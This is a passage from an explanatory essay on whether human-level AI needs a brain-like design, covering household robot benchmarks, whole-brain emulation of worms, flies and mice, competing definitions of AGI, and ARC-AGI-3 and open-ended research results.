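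Folding is the most advanced part. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, describes a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. Mixed clothing in private homes is harder to fold. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that the American company Sunday placed its robot Memo in 20 homes that autumn, with no extra training for any of them. Memo did 121 folding jobs, averaging about 15 garments each, and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. That figure measures how seldom a person had to take over, not how well Memo folded. Humanoid.guide describes an earlier test by Sunday that measured success rates.

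Other chores vary widely. *RxBrain* (2026) and *Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning* (2026) report trials with real robots, while *SLA* (2026) and *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) used simulated kitchens.

| Task | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Commercial laundry, over 200,000 towels | 99% accepted |
| Folding clothes | Real homes new to the robot, 785 folds | 99.1% |
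| Setting a table | Real robot, 100 trials | 97% |
| Picking up rubbish | Real robot, 100 trials | 68% |
| Using six appliances, with their manuals | Real robot arm, 10 tasks for each appliance | 40% |
| Closing a drawer | Simulation, 150 trials | 97.3% |
| Moving an object from cabinet to counter | Simulation, 150 trials | 21.3% |
| Loading a dishwasher | Simulation, 30 trials | 23.3% |

The robots and conditions differ, so the table can't rank the systems, but it does show that success on one chore is a poor guide to success on another. In the appliance trials, OpenAI's older general-purpose model GPT-5 completed about 19% of the steps but only 3% of the tasks, so being able to read the manual was evidently not enough.

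Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a gloomier result: robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks" but in 89.4% of those in a simulation called RLBench. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% to BEHAVIOR-1K, another simulation, where the best team completed 12.4% of tasks in full. So neither figure measures performance in real homes. The main difference is that BEHAVIOR-1K's tasks are much longer, and one mistake can spoil the result. A robot that placed each dish correctly 99% of the time would load 40 dishes without a mistake in only about two attempts out of three.

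### The dishwasher, seven years later

In 2019 Zador wrote that no machine could load a dishwasher, hunt like a predator or make a nest. Machines can now load a dishwasher. By February 2026, Rivière and Denain had described a humanoid from the company Figure that loaded and unloaded dishes, added detergent and started the machine. It took somewhat longer than a person and didn't handle cutlery, and Figure had not shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Sunday's robot, Memo, did handle cutlery, and Sunday said it could work in unfamiliar houses, but it was at least four times slower than a person.

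In August, *Kitchen Robotic Manipulation utilizing Foundation Models* (2026) described another robot moving dishes from a sink to a dishwasher. It reported success rates of 84% to 91% for picking up dishes and stacking cups, which are easier than loading a dishwasher. None of these results is a success rate for loading a full, mixed set of dirty dishes in a kitchen new to the robot. Companies are starting to sell such work anyway. In October, Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) reported on a San Francisco company that offers house cleaning by humanoid robots.

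Machines proved the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had shown that they could reliably clear up after dinner in an unfamiliar house. We would expect this if the difficulty claim were true, but it doesn't show that Moravec's explanation is right.

How long evolution worked on a skill does not seem to determine how hard it is to build. Animals were running long before any of them had hands, and nothing evolved to fold shirts, yet robots can outrun people on a track and still have trouble with a tangled pile of washing. A flat track is much easier to run on, though, than the ground a gazelle covers.

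Rivière and Denain explain this pattern better, by how much error a task allows. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without harm, but a robot reaching for a glass can't. This is why robots already deliver food and inspect underwater pipes commercially, while most household work is still in laboratory tests and pilots. Cloth adds a further problem because it changes shape when touched.

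A system working on a mathematics problem can try thousands of faulty arguments and discard them, provided that it can recognise a correct one, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo its mistake.

Robots also have far less training data. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, whereas Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from 22 types of robot, has collected somewhat more than a million recorded movements. Lloyd and Reilly expect the shortage of training data to be worse for robots and self-driving cars than for language models. To address this shortage, Sunday trained the first model for its robot Memo on human movements, with no data from robots, according to eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores*.

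If the main obstacle is a shortage of data, robots' physical skill should improve quickly as companies record more people at work. Progress should slow well before robots match people if hands need something that evolution found and recordings don't contain. Memo's results in 20 homes favour the data explanation for folding, but one chore is too little to settle the question.

### Which copies need a body

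Whether a machine needs a body to match human performance depends on which abilities count. It can match mathematicians and programmers without one. It needs a body to match a cook, but the body doesn't have to resemble a human one, and an arm on wheels may be enough.

An engineer who wants to copy how animals learn to move needs to give the machine something to act on. The squirrels that adjusted their take-off speed did so after missing their mark, and a machine that never moves would have no such errors to learn from. A simulated body could supply the errors just as well if the simulation were accurate enough. Other learning rules, such as those for recognising patterns in what an animal sees, might work on recordings alone.

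The body matters most when copying the inborn endowment. A colt's inherited walking circuits suit four legs of roughly a certain length and weight, and would be useless in a robot on wheels. Hunger and thirst are responses to the state of a body, so a machine without a stomach or blood would need another signal to trigger them. An engineer could leave out the drives and reflexes that a machine has no use for, but would then have copied only part of the endowment.

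A structural copy of a whole brain would need a body too, because the brain's wiring is arranged around signals from eyes, skin, muscles and gut. Even a perfect copy might not work normally without those signals, since no healthy brain has ever been without them. The body could be simulated, and the simulation might not have to be exact. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails. The nerves from these eyes reached the spinal cord and not the brain, yet the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw.

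Tadpoles are young and still growing, so an adult brain might adapt less well. But many adults who have lost their hearing learn to understand speech through a cochlear implant, which replaces the signals from thousands of sensory cells with those from about twenty electrodes. They usually need months of practice, during which their brains change. A copied brain could adapt similarly to an approximate body only if the copy included both a map of its connections and the rules by which they change.

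## Copying a brain directly by mapping it

Copying a brain's structure would avoid the need to repeat evolution's search, because a living brain already contains whatever the search found. An engineer with a detailed enough map of one brain could reproduce it without knowing how it evolved, what was inborn or how its owner learned the rest. *Whole-brain emulation* means scanning a particular brain in this much detail and simulating it on a computer.

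The drawback is that the engineer has to copy the brain at full size. The genome's recipe for a human takes up less than a gigabyte, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that images of a human brain sharp enough to show its synapses would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly three trillion times as much.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished emulating a brain from merely simulating it. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

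### From a living brain to a running copy

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Record as many neurons as possible while the animal is alive, and switch some of them on or off to see what changes.
2. Preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with an electron microscope.
3. Trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of this, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.
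4. Use the map and the recordings to work out how strong each connection is and how each neuron responds to its inputs.
5. Run the resulting model and connect it to a robot or a simulated body.
6. Test the model against activity and behaviour that nobody used in building it.

Imaging and tracing have advanced furthest, partly because preserved tissue can stay under a microscope for years, whereas recording has to happen while the brain is working. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling them apart. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons. In mice, one team recorded up to a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain, but only twice a second, too slow to catch single pulses.

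Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't distinguish individual cells much more than a millimetre below the surface of a living mouse's brain. Engineers copying a brain that large would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans*, whose genome is long enough to specify all its wiring, ought to be the easiest animal to copy. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a connectome of its 300 or so neurons after a 15-year project in which they traced the cells by hand on printed images with coloured pens. Their map combined parts of several worms. Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms, but nobody has built a simulated worm that does everything a real one does.

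A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not what the connections do. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011 to simulate a worm, had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour. It had to borrow values from other species for the rest. Its simulated worm can crawl but cannot respond to what it touches, because signals run only from the nervous system to the body.

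In BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, signals run both ways between the brain and the body. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, which zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does. However, the wiring supplied only part of this result, because the developers also adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

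Some of the worm's signals also bypass the wiring. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the worm's anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 such signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

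The same neurons usually touch in every worm, but as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The genome evidently has more control over which neurons touch than over which of them form synapses. This makes it risky to combine a wiring map from one worm with neural activity recorded from another.

The slow progress is weaker evidence against emulation than it may seem. Biologists could not control the worm's neurons with light until 2005, and they learned to record many of them in a moving worm even later. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. But the worm does show that a connectome alone is not enough to emulate even 300 neurons.

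### What a fly's wiring can predict

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Proofreading took 33 person-years. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,691 neurons. That reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

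The male map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to our spinal cord, through which the brain controls the legs and wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) presents another map that joins the brain and cord. Rachel Wilson, one of its creators, described the earlier maps as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*.

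Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the FlyWire map to test how far wiring alone could predict what a brain does. Each neuron in their model adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and it sends a pulse when the voltage reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties, which the team took from earlier studies. The effect of one neuron's pulse on another is:

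effect = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses between them × *W*

The sign depends on whether the neuron excites or inhibits others, which software had predicted from images of its synapses. *W* is the same across the whole brain and is the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors 100 times a second made a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

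With that one adjustment, 91% of the model's 164 predictions matched experimental results. It predicted which neurons would respond to sugar, water or a touch on the antennae, and which ones the fly needed for feeding or grooming. This is strong evidence that much of a fly's behaviour can be predicted from its wiring. But the tests concentrated on two circuits that biologists already knew well, and the model has no body, doesn't learn and has no neurons that fire without a stimulus.

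Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system that covers 64 types of neuron. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the model to detect movement in film clips by adjusting the properties of each type. It then reproduced the results of more than two dozen earlier experiments. Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* credits the predictions to "only the connectome", but the model also depended on the researchers knowing what this part of the brain is for. Nobody could supply such a specific task for most of a human brain.

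### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and then ate. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote of "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", as Futurism reported.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and uses it to start grooming or feeding, or to set the fly's speed and direction. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

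The brain model therefore influenced when the fly walked and where it turned, but not how it walked. The team used only a few of a fly's more than 1,000 command neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. The simulated eyes had little effect on the fly's behavior, and the model had no hunger and could not learn.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues released a "digital sphinx" with a worm's brain and a fly's body. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly and used reinforcement learning to train a network linking the worm's motor neurons to the fly's muscles, and the fly walked. Neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might have done as well as Eon's brain model. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a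 fly".

The sphinx shows that a virtual fly's walking is almost no evidence that its brain is accurate. It casts less doubt on the predictions about feeding and grooming, which the model made before it had a body. Shiu and colleagues had also run a control in which they shuffled the strengths of the connections. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, a LessWrong post that describes the control, concludes that the wiring constrains the simulation quite tightly.

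Other 2026 projects use a connectome as a starting point for training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller with the wiring of a whole fly brain and trained it to move a simulated fly. It learned from less experience than networks with other designs, which suggests that the fly's wiring contains a useful inductive bias, but the behaviour came from training. Training also produced the behaviour of many of the fly brains that appeared online that autumn playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that the fly in one popular video had trained on a single song and couldn't play others.

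### How much detail a copy needs

A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons. It leaves out their exact strengths and delays, and each neuron's electrical properties. Most connectomes also omit several other things that could matter:

- *Neuromodulators*, such as dopamine, change how whole groups of neurons respond.
- *Electrical synapses* pass current directly between cells, and ordinary scans often miss them.
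- *Glia*, the brain's other main kind of cell, influence how synapses work.
- *Gene expression*, meaning which genes are active in a cell, determines which receptors and ion channels it has.

Nobody knows which of these a faithful copy needs, and the answer probably depends on how long the copy has to run. Shiu and colleagues needed none of them to predict how a fly reacts to sugar. A copy that had to behave normally for a day would need something that makes it hungry and then full. Over a year, it would also need rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear, because without them it couldn't form lasting memories.

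A further test of a brain scan is whether it captures old memories. If they are stored in the pattern and size of synapses, a good enough map should contain them. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, describes a planned $100,000 prize for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static brain scan.

Experiments on small animals could settle much of the question of what has to be copied. Researchers could collect every kind of data from the same worm or fly, build a model, and remove one feature at a time from the model to see what goes wrong. A fly has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, but only around 0.01% of them share a synapse. If pairs without a synapse have little direct effect on each other, researchers would have only about two million influences to measure. The worm's neuropeptides are a reason to doubt that assumption.

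Rules learned from flies may also fail in mammals. Mineault points out that a fly's wiring largely determines what its circuits do, while much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

Extra detail can make scanning much harder without making the simulation much slower. If gene expression only determines a neuron's fixed properties, the computer can store those properties and doesn't have to simulate the genes. The simulation needs more computation when it has to track more processes inside each cell from moment to moment.

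Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s to simulate, using models that treat it as a single point or divide it into five compartments. At the same rates, a human brain would take:

86 billion neurons × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s = 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Between 26 and 340 chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do that much arithmetic, but storing the model would take more chips. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, it would occupy 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each. If every neuron needed the most detailed kind of compartment model, at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, the arithmetic alone would take 860,000 chips.

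Large brain simulations already exist, but they lack a detailed map of the brain's wiring. Lu and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated its connections from brain scans that lump together everything within a 3-millimetre cube, so the wiring below that scale was mostly guesswork. After fitting, the network's activity correlated well with one person's brain scans. The simulation shows that computers can handle this many neurons, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can copy a brain.

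### From fly to mouse to human

In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, the largest piece of mammalian brain that anyone has mapped together with its activity. The team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The tissue is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain and contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. Software traced the neurons, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry their signals.

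The largest piece of human brain mapped so far is a similar volume of cortex, which surgeons removed during epilepsy surgery. It is less than a millionth of a brain. Experts had proofread 104 of the about 16,000 cells in the first release, spending more than three and a half hours on each.

The table applies the same assumptions to all three species. The image sizes are for a resolution of 10 nanometres, and the computation uses the figures for mouse neurons.

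| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Raw images | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Mapping at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Mapping at $1 per neuron | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Computation (FLOP/s) | 4 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects have cut this to about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. To stay within its budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, mapping would have to cost no more than about $14 and $1.16 per neuron, respectively.

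The cost of proofreading determines whether such prices are realistic. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 to $21 billion. Newer software makes far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it has brought the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre down to about that of imaging it. If that held for the whole mouse brain, its connectome would cost $400 to $600 million, or $6 to $9 per neuron. At that price per neuron, a human connectome would still cost at least $500 billion.

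Better AI will probably make tracing cheaper still, but it can't replace the microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes now used for this work. A human brain has well over 2,000 times the volume, so imaging one the same way in the same time would take about 100,000. Some labs are trying to avoid using electron microscopes by swelling the tissue until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. This method also lets them label some of the proteins that electron microscopes don't show.

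According to the overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. That is plausible for mapping, which teams have already done for flies, but optimistic for the other steps, because nobody has recorded the activity of a whole fly brain neuron by neuron. Emulating a human brain would require lower prices, equipment that doesn't exist yet, and a way to infer function from structure that works in mammals. Methods would have to change greatly for a human emulation to arrive within a couple of decades.

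### What a working copy would show

A working emulation of a human brain would show that a computer can do what a human brain does, which Penrose and the dualists deny. Its makers could build it without understanding intelligence, just as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. They would need to know which details of the brain to copy, but not why those details produce thought.

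Researchers might come to understand the brain after copying it, because they could record every neuron in the copy, restart it from the same moment as often as they liked and switch off any part. These experiments would raise serious ethical questions if the copy could suffer.

A copy could behave normally and match recordings of the brain's activity without being faithful, because different combinations of neuron and synapse properties can produce much the same activity. A stricter test is to silence the same neurons in the animal and in the model and check that both change in the same way, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding. Nobody could do this neuron by neuron in a living person, so confidence in a human copy would have to come mainly from testing the method in animals.

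The copy would also have one person's limits. An emulated plumber would know plumbing but be no better at algebra than the original. At the speeds of Lu and colleagues' simulation, one day of the plumber's thinking would take two to four months to compute. Faster hardware could remove that delay, and the owner of one copy could run many, but each would start with the same gaps in knowledge and bad habits.

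Machines matched people at mathematics and programming before anyone had emulated a worm, so engineers who only want that performance have little reason to wait for a brain map. An emulation does have a clearer standard of success than "human-level intelligence" in general, because its makers can compare it with a particular brain.

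## Whether human-level intelligence is a definite target

An engineer who isn't copying one particular brain needs some other way to tell when a machine has reached human level. The usual name for the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Zador ended his 2019 paper by arguing that "general" is the wrong word for it. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

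1. What people want from AGI is a machine that closely matches human abilities, which are a specialised set.
2. Only a machine with a structure like a brain's could match them so closely.
3. Engineers will therefore have to build it on the brain's design principles.

If he is right, matching human performance requires copying much of the brain's structure, and there is little difference between those two targets.

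### How close a match people want

The second premise looked stronger in 2019, when artificial networks were far worse than people at language and reasoning. By late 2026 language models could discuss almost any subject and had proved famous theorems, though their structure was not much like a brain's. A transformer sends each token through a fixed stack of layers, and its parameters normally stay the same after training. In a brain, signals loop back between regions, synapses change with use, and the hypothalamus and brainstem produce drives.

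Zador could answer that the models do follow the brain's principles at a more general level. They consist of many simple, connected units working in parallel, an idea he says the field took from the nervous system. But if that is all he means, engineers have already taken his advice, and his argument gives them no reason to copy anything more.

Zador could also answer, correctly, that the models don't match human abilities closely, since they far exceed people at some things and are worse at others. But few people who want AGI want a very close match. A machine that matched us in every respect would forget telephone numbers, fall for optical illusions and get worse at arithmetic when tired. As the match gets closer, it becomes more plausible that only a brain-like machine could achieve it, but people have less reason to want it. Zador needs one standard of closeness that makes both premises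 true, and he doesn't give one.

His comparison with flight has the same weakness. An aeroplane can't dive for fish, but it isn't built to. People use boats to fish and helicopters to hover. Aeroplanes and birds both get lift from wings, but an engineer can learn that principle as easily from a wind tunnel as from a bird.

The comparison does support Zador in one way. A single gull can fish, hover and travel, as well as feed itself and reproduce, whereas the boat, the helicopter and the aeroplane are separate machines. They are little help to someone who wants one machine that does everything. This is less of a problem for software, because a language model can hand work to other programs, which is much easier than combining a boat with an aeroplane.

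### General or specialised

LeCun shares Zador's view of human abilities. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" and that "AGI" is therefore a misnomer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported.

Mathematics supports LeCun up to a point. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which Zador also cites, every learning method does badly on some kinds of data. Brains are also limited by the number of ways they can be wired. For example, a panel of 60 lights, each on or off, can show 2⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁸, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ possible rules for answering yes or no to every pattern. Zador's list of a brain's connections is 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits long, which allows at most 2 to the power of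 3.7 × 10¹⁵ different wirings. Even if every wiring produced a different rule, brains would cover practically none of the possible rules.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, also deny that people are truly general. According to The Decoder, they think that the brain covers "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

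Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argues that the brain resembles a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, so in theory it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The same argument applies to a laptop, which with unlimited time and memory could find any computable pattern by trying every program until one fitted the data. A person differs from the laptop in learning more quickly.

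A better defence for Hassabis is that almost all the missing rules are ones nobody needs to learn. Almost all the rules for the panel lack any pattern, and the shortest way to state such a rule is to list all its answers, which would fill about 144 petabytes. A learner is general in a useful sense if it can learn most of the regularities that occur in the world, and people do fairly well by that standard. They have learned to read, fly aircraft and do algebra, although evolution didn't specifically prepare them for any of these.

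People are also bad at some useful problems. Biologists could not reliably work out a protein's folded shape from its sequence until AlphaFold, a program from Hassabis's company, learned to predict it. So human intelligence is more general than that of other animals, but still specialised relative to the range of useful problems a machine might solve.

Zador starts from the same premise as Goldfeder and colleagues but gives engineers the opposite advice. Zador wants them to copy the brain more closely, while Goldfeder's group wants them to stop aiming at the human set of abilities and build specialised machines that surpass people. Which advice is right depends on whether the human set of abilities is the goal, and the premise can't determine that.

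In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) defends the idea of general intelligence by treating it as the capacity to acquire any new skill rapidly. He calls it arbitrary to define AGI as a point on a scale of adult abilities, because children have the same general intelligence as adults and lack only the training data. "Any" is too strong, for the reason the panel of lights illustrates, but "any skill that people can learn" would serve his argument just as well.

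### Six definitions

The main definitions of the goal differ in whether a machine must already have human abilities or only be able to learn them, and in which abilities count:

- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".
- François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the puzzles defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
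- OpenAI's charter of 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do.
- Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes his "Einstein Test", which is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity.
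- Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that they do and can also fill gaps where people are incapable.

"Human level" can refer to standards of very different difficulty. Nearly every adult would meet Legg's standard, but nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed the Einstein Test.

### Ten domains and one score

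Hendrycks and colleagues make their definition measurable with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed it from more than a century of test results, by finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The definition uses ten domains from the theory, each worth 10%, and a machine reaches AGI at 100%. These are the scores for two OpenAI models:

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
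|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Psychologists had settled the structure long before these models existed, so nobody could choose domains to suit a particular system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers this a strength of the definition, because anyone who later wants to drop a domain that a machine fails has to revise the definition openly.

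Parts of the score also have a low ceiling. The mathematics domain stops at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks in it. A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would therefore score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5.

Critics object more to averaging the domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that in a simple average, great strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A machine with full marks in nine of ten domains would score 90% even if it could not store memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent.

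One alternative is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, but then a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, which seems too harsh. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed parts of both his temporal lobes, and afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. He still held conversations, did crosswords and scored above average on intelligence tests, so zero would be the wrong score for him. But he also needed other people's care for the rest of his life, which nobody would expect from a score near 90%. A single number can't describe both his ability to work something out in a minute and how well he could manage over a year.

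Memory storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. A full score on memory storage would have raised its total to 67%, leaving large gaps in speed, vision, working memory and accurate recall.

### Unfamiliar games and lasting memories

The best evidence on new skills comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games, which require only core knowledge, much like the basic concepts that Spelke thinks people are born with.

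In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in its standard set-up and 99.9% in another. The difference is in the software around the model. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the other preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The higher score is the better comparison with people, who keep their train of thought between moves, while the standard set-up is better for comparing different companies' models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

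These results come close to meeting ARC Prize's definition for one kind of skill. They don't show that a machine can acquire *any* skill as efficiently as a person, which taken literally would include riding a bicycle. They also measure efficiency only within the game, leaving out both the model's pretraining and the person's upbringing and biological inheritance.

Learning a game in an afternoon also differs from learning a job over several months. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes how an agent can carry lessons forward without changing its parameters during a game. It works roughly like this:

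1. The agent guesses a rule of the game and tests it with a short series of actions.
2. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable bits of program into files.
3. When its context (the text it can work with at one time) fills up, it starts a new one and reads the files.

Frieder's agent ran on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Reynolds would not call this memory. He says that models use long contexts and outside storage to fake persistence. The dispute resembles the one about Otto's notebook, and in both cases the storage location doesn't matter under a definition based on performance. If the agent applies a correction a week later without a reminder, it has met the memory part of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard.

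Notes can't fully capture some skills, though. An experienced editor or nurse, for example, notices that something is wrong before being able to say what. An agent that learns only through its files may therefore keep the rules of a job but lose this kind of judgment. Further training could put such skills into the model's parameters, but the results on games don't show whether a model can keep training this way for months without losing older abilities.

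### Work that a computer can't check

A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether a research question was worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They gave leading agents open-ended AI research tasks, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

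Other tests had similar results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

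Training methods are a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a computer can supply millions of rewards in mathematics and programming. Essays and research plans need human judges, who are slow and disagree with one another.

The size of the gap depends on what one compares. Researchers often measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted as the time they take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap between the benchmark estimates and the companies' figures had grown between June and October.

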